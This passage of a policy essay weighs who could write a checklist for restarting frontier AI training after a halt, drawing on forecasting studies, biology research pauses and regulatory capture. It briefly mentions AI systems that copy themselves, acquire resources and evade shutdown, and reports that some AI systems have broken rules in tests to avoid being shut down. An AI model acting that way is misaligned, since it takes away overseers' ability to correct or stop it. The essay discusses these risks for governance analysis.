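4. Publish together, whatever the result. If the sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion. If one side walks out, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened.

Kahneman and Hertwig wrote separate discussions, as that last provision allows, because they still interpreted the results differently. Such disagreement is common. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, about 34% of participants reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side. Even so, 27 of the 29 would collaborate this way again, nine of them with some reservations. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned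 a collaboration replied.

Collaboration between people who disagree usually produces a more precise claim. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants, that tested three rival theories about whether people's politics affects how readily they update their beliefs on new evidence. Its subtitle gives the outcome as "The Answer Depends on the Question". A checklist author could use a conditional answer like this, since an item can specify which models and uses it applies to. The adopter would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk.

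### Eleven against eleven

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The sceptics were catastrophe sceptics as defined above, and the study had no separate group for alignment sceptics.

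Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. In about 35 moderated video calls, pairs of opponents summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions.

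The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

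In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. The cruxes are a better guide to what a joint checklist would look like. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk if a given event happened by 2030. The starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
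|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimates have halved | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |

The evaluator question, which named the testing organisation METR, was expected to do the most to bring the sides together, but it would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Much of that would come from the evaluator finding nothing, which would slightly reassure the concerned group. If the evaluator did find these abilities, the sceptics would become ten times more worried, but they thought the chance of that was only 1%. Some of the concerned participants thought such a finding would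 show that the danger was closer, while others thought it would show that the tests were working.

The alignment solution is the closest of the four to an item on a restart checklist. Both groups gave it a 5% chance. It would remove almost all of the concerned group's worry and make no difference to the median sceptic, who would see no reason to delay training for it. A panel that kept only items that mattered to both sides would drop this one, even though it addresses the main reason the concerned members wanted a halt.

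The groups were closer on longer timescales. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. But the median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic gave 2450. Both groups might therefore sign a checklist item that applied only to systems above a stated level of capability, though the sceptics would expect it to matter much later.

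These numbers are fragile because they come from 22 people, who spent about ten minutes on most of the crux questions. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of existential risk if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version, but 17% when participants spent about an hour on a similar question. Concerned participants also often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several then changed them because of policy news. A panel should write down what would change its members' minds, but it can't assume that they will react as they predicted.

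### Later evidence

The 2023 project grew out of a larger 2022 tournament, and some of the tournament's questions have since been resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both camps underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and domain experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

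But across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the people who worry more were about as accurate as the other group, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views of long-term risk. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

A more encouraging result came from Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. In July 2025, several of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Before that, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had called the two camps' biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", and Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find.

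They then wrote down what they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought the group together, drafted the text from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* includes several points that could go into a checklist. Alignment is unsolved, and models will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss. Developers should not rely on alignment as their last line of defence, and nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems. Outside auditors should test models during training as well as at the end.

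The agreement ends at much more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think other means of control will help manage AI even if alignment remains imperfect. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A panel like this could probably write a good list for the next generation of models but would disagree about the lists for later generations.

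Opponents can also agree on a claim that is false. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics AI systems have produced this year. The wider argument continued, and in May Thompson (2026) was still asking in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was normal.

### Deadlock

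The forecasting study is critics' best evidence that a mixed panel would deadlock. If 22 well-informed people can argue for eight weeks and barely change their minds, a panel deciding when companies may resume training is unlikely to do better.

Panel members can support the same checklist item without agreeing on the size of the risk. One participant argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%. *Common Ground* is also some evidence that opponents can agree on precautions while disagreeing about the future. However, it had few authors, all of whom had chosen to take part, and they were not deciding whether anyone could resume training.

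Some members may also want a deadlock. If a halt lasts until the panel produces a list, an alignment sceptic can extend it by objecting to every draft. If the halt expires on a fixed date, a catastrophe sceptic can use the same tactic to delay the list until training resumes without one. An adopter could reduce the temptation to stall by setting a deadline and announcing which text would take effect if the panel missed it, preferably one that neither side liked. The panel would also need a way to turn split opinions into checklist items and record who dissented.

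A panel might avoid deadlock by agreeing on things that matter less. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in experiments designed to distinguish several theories of consciousness at once. Each experiment needed a prediction from every theory, which can push a team towards testing peripheral points. A restart panel could easily agree that developers must keep complete logs, but never write an item on whether a system's goals are what its developers intended. To prevent this, the arbiter could ask each side to name the problem it cares about most and require the panel to draft an item on it, even if some members object to the result.

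### False balance

Giving sceptics seats on the panel can make a fringe view look like half of expert opinion, as journalists did with climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of a sample of articles in leading American newspapers had given roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, long after most climate scientists had accepted the human role. A checklist panel with equal numbers on each side could give the same false impression, and its members would have more influence than people quoted in a newspaper.

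The comparison with climate science is weak for now, because AI researchers have no similar consensus that a panel could distort. The Singapore Consensus records the split among them. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither figure supports treating catastrophe sceptics or people who worry about extinction as cranks.

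A panel with equal numbers of sceptics and concerned experts can still misrepresent expert opinion if it leaves out people with views in between. The Forecasting Research Institute chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1%, and concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. An expert who put the risk at 3% would probably have fitted neither group. That was reasonable in a study of disagreement, but a panel chosen the same way would exclude many people with the most typical views.

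One researcher surveyed by Isch and colleagues disliked that adversarial collaboration suggests an argument has "two (and only two)" sides. The forecasting study found large differences within each group as well. A restart panel would need at least catastrophe sceptics, alignment sceptics, people who expect current alignment methods to work, and undecided people.

A seat on the panel also need not come with a veto. The method gives opponents the right to propose a test and put their predictions on record. A member who cannot name any result that would change their mind has little to contribute to an item's evidence, and the arbiter can say so publicly. Requiring members to name such a result would exclude few of the sceptics in the 2023 study, since most could name something that would worry them more. The requirement would be harder on alignment sceptics, whose main claim is about systems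 that nobody has built. They could fairly object that a rule favouring testable claims favours the people who see no danger yet.

### Choosing the sceptics

Whoever decides who counts as a sceptic can influence the checklist without writing any of it. A company could fill the alignment sceptics' seats with its own cautious employees. A government that wanted a long halt could pick catastrophe sceptics who were easy to embarrass.

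The 2023 study shows how quickly the question of who represents each side comes up, even when nothing depends on the answer. To recruit the concerned group, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, then searched more widely. They chose the sceptics for their low forecasts, good written reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Neither group elected its members, so a catastrophe sceptic outside the study could reasonably say that the 11 sceptics in it did not speak for anyone else.

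Past accuracy did not correlate with views on long-term risk, so it will not settle who deserves a seat. Instead, each camp could nominate its own members from people who had published a clear position before the halt began. That would prevent people from switching camps at the last minute, but someone would still have to decide which camps existed. The adopter could at least publish its criteria and the names of the people it turned down.

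One of the most common pieces of advice from participants in past collaborations was to choose opponents who are respectful and curious. But the sceptics whose signatures would carry most weight may be the combative ones, who have staked their reputations on a public position. If they refuse to join, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting their less prominent collaborators. This might produce a better checklist, but the signature of a colleague of LeCun's would not protect it as much as LeCun's own would.

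## Whose acceptance the list needs, and what earlier research pauses show

LeCun's signature might reassure people who find fears about AI overblown, but a restart checklist needs much wider acceptance. Governments must adopt it, developers must follow it, scientists must respect it and the public must at least tolerate it. Any of these groups could make it fail. If one government rejected the list and let its companies train, companies elsewhere would demand the same freedom. Scientists who thought an item was meaningless could refuse to work on it or to judge the evidence. Voters who believed industry had written the list for its own benefit could elect politicians who promised to scrap it.

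### Where legitimacy comes from

A decision has legitimacy when people go along with it, even if they dislike it, because they accept that whoever made it had the right to do so. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* distinguishes three sources of legitimacy. "Input" legitimacy comes from the participation of the people affected, "output" legitimacy from results that work for them, and "throughput" legitimacy from a decision-making process that is effective, open, accountable and willing to hear from interested groups.

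Nobody could tell whether a restart checklist had worked until companies had trained new models under it and some time had passed without a disaster. Early acceptance would therefore depend on who took part in writing it and how fairly they worked. Good results might later make up for narrow participation, but a list that failed would lose acceptance however fairly it was written.

David Cash and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003): why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, and found that advice is more likely to be effective when its audience sees it as relevant, credible and fair at once. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), defines advice as relevant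 if it bears on a choice somebody has to make, credible if it seems scientifically sound, and fair if the process behind it seems unbiased and considered the audience's concerns.

Advice that falls short on one of these can fail even if it does well on the other two. The countries in the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they had little interest in. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

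Improving one quality can also damage another. If officials help draft the list, scientists are more likely to address the right questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the answers. Most people cannot check the science themselves, so they judge its credibility by who produced it. Chinese officials might therefore distrust a test from CAISI.

The table roughly scores each kind of author, based on the bodies that exist today. The factors in the first two rows together determine whether people see the author as fair.

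| | International panel | Safety institutes | Developers | Panel of people who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | High: members from many countries | Medium: ten governments, without China | Low: companies only | Medium: many opinions, perhaps few countries |
| Procedure | High, if it publishes drafts and comments | Medium: public methods, secret questions | Low: private meetings | Medium: depends on who picks the members |
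| Results so far | Respected reports, no binding standards | Test methods, no pass marks | Voluntary policies, some since loosened | Small studies and one joint statement |
| Credibility | High | High on testing | Medium: the best data and the most to gain | High where opponents agree |
| Relevance | Medium: broad reports, little detail | High | High | Medium: may settle for side issues |

If Cash and colleagues are right, the developers cannot make up for their low scores on fairness by contributing more data. The international panel has a less serious problem, since its members could learn to write more detailed items. The panel of people who disagree would probably win the most acceptance from scientists, but a government has no particular reason to obey a group just because its members disagree.

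### What AI experts prefer

Experts have already given their views on who should set thresholds for advanced AI, the points above which developers must take extra precautions. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 did (44%). They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 people rated each of these five:

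| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts disagreed most with the one letting companies set thresholds alone. They also agreed strongly (+1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process. They still wanted companies to contribute (+1.12), though they were keener on input from academics (+1.43) and less keen on input from the general public (+0.66). Some doubted that the public knew enough to help.

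These results are weak evidence about a restart checklist. Most invitations went to the expert network of the OECD, which China does not belong to, and about 61% of participants who gave a location were in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The survey therefore can't show which author Chinese officials or companies would accept. Its questions were also about thresholds for taking precautions, not conditions for ending a halt, and none of the five options was a panel of scientists alone.

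The winning option also gives a seat to almost everyone who might object, but it leaves open who would write the text and what would happen if the members disagreed. People who approve of a panel in a survey may still resist any of its decisions that cost them money.

When an OECD expert group discussed the survey's early results in November 2024, some members separated two questions that the survey had combined. They argued that how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, while evidence can help to establish how large the risk is (OECD, 2025). OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at a later workshop with UK AISI warned that a numerical threshold can hide the value judgement in it. This supports giving the public more say over a checklist's standards than over its evidence.

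### Four pauses in biology

Biologists have more experience than AI researchers with stopping risky work and deciding how to restart it.

| Pause | Length | Who wrote the restart conditions | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from July 1974 | 7 months | A small committee of biologists | A show of hands at a conference |
| H5N1 influenza, from January 2012 | 12 months | The researchers who had paused | Their own letter |
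| Gain-of-function funding, from October 2014 | 38 months | A federal advisory board, then officials | A new system of review |
| Gain-of-function funding, from May 2025 | Unfinished | The White House | A ban on some research, with 40 projects still suspended in September 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. Paul Berg of Stanford University, who had postponed an experiment of this kind, led a committee for the US National Academy of Sciences. In July 1974 its members asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health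 (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to develop guidelines.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest insider account. Fredrickson directed the NIH during most of the controversy, so he had a stake in how it looked. Berg chose the final guest list for the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which would decide whether to resume the research. About 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries came, nearly all of them molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists.

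Working groups sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched the more dangerous ones with stricter containment. Sydney Brenner, a biologist working in Britain, persuaded many participants to add "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A scientist who met the conditions for an experiment could go ahead without anyone having to prove first that recombinant DNA was safe.

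The organisers wrote their statement on the last night, and participants approved it by a show of hands at lunchtime the next day. Only four or five voted against. One was Stanley Cohen, who complained that he could not support a text without seeing the wording. Another was James Watson, who had helped to call for the moratorium but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions. An NIH committee adopted the statement almost immediately as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the agency issued full guidelines in June 1976.

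The guest list left out the public and some relevant experts. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until ordinary people could take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

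The arguments the conference had avoided began soon afterwards. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council held a heated televised meeting about banning the research entirely, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Fredrickson describes about five years of recriminations, with bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. By 1977 Berg was calling the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous", as quoted in Distillations.

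Cambridge settled its dispute by appointing a board of residents, which included a nurse, a nun and an engineer but no molecular biologists. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with slightly stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council agreed. The residents' conditions were close to the scientists', which suggests that much of the anger, at least in Cambridge, was about who had made the decision.

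The NIH did not substantially relax the conditions until the end of 1978. By then researchers had more experience and the feared accidents had not happened, and these good results eventually led to the acceptance that Berg's guest list had not secured.

### H5N1 influenza

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board at first wanted scientific journals to leave out key details, in case terrorists used them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a pause on such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

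Forty of the researchers ended the moratorium on modified H5N1 virus research with a letter in *Science* and *Nature* on 23 January 2013, as CIDRAP News reported in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). They wrote that the pause had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. Those aims were to explain the benefits of the research, describe the existing safety measures and give governments time to review their policies. None of them required a finding that could have gone against the researchers.

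Fouchier stressed that all 40 people who signed the pause also signed the restart and thought the benefits outweighed the risks, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. Their agreement means little because the people who decided to stop and restart the research were people who wanted to do it. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He also complained that handpicked panelists, and scientists and funders with possible conflicts of interest, had dominated the year's official meetings. A *Nature* editorial agreed that an independent assessment was still missing, but credited the pause with bringing more scrutiny to claims about public health benefits.

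The researchers did not wait for every government either. WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported that Japan and the United States were still working on their rules, so scientists with American funding could not resume. Kawaoka had to wait, but Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that the NIH did not fund.

The settlement lasted 21 months, until October 2014, when the US government stopped funding this kind of research after a series of accidents at federal laboratories.

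### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The 2014 pause on this research covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It affected 18 projects, and officials later exempted seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The government said the pause would last until broad deliberation produced a new policy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had earlier wanted to withhold details of the H5N1 papers, wrote the recommendations. The board and the National Academies both held public meetings, according to ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies*. The White House turned the advice into guidance for federal agencies in January 2017. The health department adopted a review framework that December, and the NIH lifted the pause on 19 December.

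Many more people had a say in this pause than in the H5N1 pause, and deciding took more than three times as long. But this pause ended because a system for reviewing projects existed, even though nobody had shown that the experiments had become safer. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end the same way.

The health department's group had reviewed only four projects when ASPR published *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. Scientists may have proposed few dangerous experiments, or officials may have referred too few for review. The framework applied only to research the department funded, so privately funded laboratories and most foreign ones fell outside it.

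### The pause of May 2025

The US government adopted a broader policy in 2024, and universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline passed in September without a new policy, as Reason (2025) noted. The government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late.

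The new federal policy on gain-of-function research bans federal funding for seven categories of research, including work that makes pathogens spread more easily or brings back extinct ones such as the 1918 flu virus. An independent body will review borderline projects. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the ban covers research with a "substantial risk" of producing certain outcomes that could have significant negative consequences for society. Words like "substantial" and "significant" would leave the standard of a checklist item open to interpretation.

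Scientists on both sides of the older debate disliked the vagueness. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious diseases. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, was happier with the policy and praised its case-by-case review of borderline work, since no list can anticipate everything biologists might try.

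Meanwhile, 40 projects that the government had suspended in 2025 remained suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Federal agencies had up to 120 more days to issue detailed guidance. The slow writing of the rules had become the main reason researchers on these projects could not work.

The order also shows that a careful process may do little to protect a policy. The 2024 policy built on years of consultation, but it depended on the president's support, and a new president stopped it one day before it was due to take effect. A later president could also stop a restart checklist that only one administration had accepted.

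### What carries over to AI

Excluding people from the drafting made a restart quicker, but it did not end their objections. After Asilomar, objectors turned to city councils and Congress, and after the H5N1 letter, the same dispute returned within two years. Public opposition might have followed Asilomar whoever had attended, but the Cambridge board suggests that hearing from residents earlier would have helped. Whoever writes an AI checklist could hold similar hearings during a halt, when nobody would have to stop work for them.

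In three of the four pauses, restrictions could be enforced mainly because the US government paid for the research. The NIH could turn a conference statement into working rules in days, and it could keep Kawaoka waiting after his colleagues had declared the pause over. AI companies mostly spend their own and their investors' money, so a government cannot stop them by withholding grants. It would need a law, or control over the specialised chips used for training. Developers' acceptance would matter more than biologists' did, because a company that rejected the list could sue, lobby or move its training abroad.

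The biologists' restart conditions were also easier to meet. A laboratory could resume work once it had better equipment and a weakened strain of bacteria, but items on an alignment checklist might require discoveries that nobody knows how to make. For some items, the checklist could follow the Asilomar approach and allow limited training under strict security before anyone had solved the underlying problem. Fredrickson describes how scientists had forbidden the experiments that could have shown how dangerous the work was. Alignment researchers would face the same difficulty if they could not train the systems they needed to study, and allowing limited training would ease it.

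Containment is a weaker safeguard for AI, however. The bacteria discussed at Asilomar were not trying to escape, while some AI systems have already broken rules in tests to avoid being shut down. A good safety record would also be less informative, because years of work with the same strain of bacteria can show that it is harmless, but a safe record with today's models is limited evidence about much more capable ones.

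The commercial stake is also larger than it was at Asilomar, where most of the scientists worked at universities or public institutes. Business interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors, helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The industry grew up under existing rules, whereas a restart checklist would apply to companies that already have customers, investors and rivals.

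A biologist who waited an extra year lost some publications and perhaps the credit for a discovery, while an AI company that waited could lose its market and its investors' money. Companies therefore have much stronger reasons than biologists had to fight a demanding list, and stronger reasons to make sure it binds everyone else.

Rivalry between countries is a bigger problem than the number of countries involved. Scientists from many countries attended Asilomar, including several from the Soviet Union. Their spokesman said at the end that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Soviet government was then secretly expanding a biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. The conference had no way to detect this and did not try to, because it was meant to prevent accidents by scientists acting in good faith.

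An AI halt would depend mainly on the governments of the United States and China, but their companies would have to restart together. When Fouchier resumed work before Kawaoka, Kawaoka risked at most losing a scientific race. If Chinese companies restarted six months before American ones, or the reverse, the government left behind might abandon the checklist to catch up. So the list needs an author that both governments accept, and no existing official body qualifies. The United States opposed the UN panel and has no adviser on the International AI Safety Report, and China is outside the network of safety institutes.

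## How each author could be captured

An author that Washington and Beijing both trusted at the start could still be influenced while writing the checklist. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture: the process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, every consultation would count as capture, since companies take part in order to affect the result. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, which requires influence through a particular mechanism and an outcome that goes against the public interest, so a developer who persuaded a drafter to drop a meaningless test would not have captured the drafter.

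The second half of that test is hard to apply to a restart checklist, because people who disagree about the risks of AI also disagree about which outcome would be bad. If the checklist required a detection rate of 95%, someone who wanted 99% might see capture, while someone who would have accepted 90% might think the requirement sensible. It is easier to check how someone could influence the author.

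### Money, staff, information and appointments

Funding, whether a grant, a contract or free computing time, can damage a test without changing any of its questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built, and Epoch disclosed this late. When OpenAI announced a high score, Epoch's lead mathematician believed it but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own evaluation, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

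People also move between companies and the bodies that oversee them. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. Another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. A drafter who hopes for such a job has a reason to leave out checklist items a future employer would fail.

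Developers' control of information is harder to notice. Even outsiders with special access see only part of a company. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic kept customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

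Someone who controls appointments may not need any other influence. In September the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the European Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy. Campaign groups had complained about possible conflicts of interest, including a company chairmanship (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

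An international panel could be captured mainly through appointments, because governments nominate or approve its members. The UN limits its panel to two members per country, which stops one government from packing it, but a group of allies still could. A government whose companies lead the field could nominate scientists who work with those companies, while one whose companies are far behind could nominate people who wouldn't be satisfied by any evidence.

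Safety institutes are most vulnerable to capture through control of the information they receive, at least while American developers share their models voluntarily. If a law made access compulsory, the bigger worry would be a minister's power to replace an institute's director or rewrite its instructions.

Developers lose revenue every month the halt lasts, so they have a financial conflict of interest even if no one captures them. A few large developers could also capture a checklist written on behalf of the whole industry, for instance by requiring tests that small companies could not afford.

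A panel of people who disagree is most vulnerable to capture by whoever chooses which sides are represented. It is almost as vulnerable to capture by funders, since a handful of philanthropists pay for much of the research on AI risk.

### Groups that want no restart

Groups other than companies also have a stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of education, health care, finance, the law and the media, and that these groups may try to steer a regulator too. They would gain from each extra month of a halt, and so would a government whose companies had fallen behind. A campaign group might see every delay as a success.

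Any of them could seek a permanent ban without openly arguing for it, by asking for a single checklist item that requires a mathematical proof that a system will behave safely in every situation. Nobody knows how to provide such a proof.

These groups usually have less money than the AI companies. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. But if a halt continues until developers meet every item, people who want no restart can prolong it by winning the argument over a single item.

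### Research on industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most were in the United States and worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers promised anonymity, showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most at the time.

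Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through universities in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. Influence through the media and the status that politicians grant to technology executives and engineers each came up in 7.

The most important finding for a checklist concerns agenda-setting. Some experts worried that companies' own safety policies had become the starting point for regulation. If those policies became mandatory, as Jakub Pachocki hopes, everyone else would be arguing about items the companies had chosen. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than their opponents, and compared arguing with them there to disputing the military's own statistics with the military. Much of a restart checklist would consist of such technical detail.

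Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules designed to keep competitors out. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) gives an example of a company backing a weak rule. When campaigners wanted to ban the police from using facial recognition, Microsoft instead supported a Washington State law that provided for optional audits. A developer might likewise welcome a restart checklist if its items were easy to meet.

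The interviews show what informed people believed in early 2024, but they don't measure influence. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues left out pressure from groups other than companies.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 articles, all published around the AI Act negotiations or one of three international AI summits. The most common cases involved companies' narratives about regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. The count reflects what people wrote about during heavy lobbying. It also treats the claim about innovation as a sign of capture, though the claim is sometimes true.

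### Developers' own escape clauses

In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez (2026) recalled in a podcast. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, since holding back a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already on sale.

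In a restart checklist, the clause would let the least careful developer set the standard for the others. If one company broke the halt, every competitor could claim the exemption. Under OpenAI's version, each would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. If a checklist needed an emergency exception, it would be safer to let only the adopter invoke it.

Anthropic changed its safety commitments without citing a rival. In September 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, for more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. By then its policy set out capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a revision in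 October 2024 had replaced the 2023 policy. Its website linked to a marked-up comparison that discussed the change.

Anthropic had disclosed the change to anyone who read the right document, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it. The original promise would have been especially useful on a restart checklist because it required the company to write the next standard before it had a model that needed to meet it.

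### The EU's Code of Practice

Independent experts have already written one set of rules for frontier developers, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It explains how companies that provide general-purpose models can meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Companies can refuse to sign the Code, but then they must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

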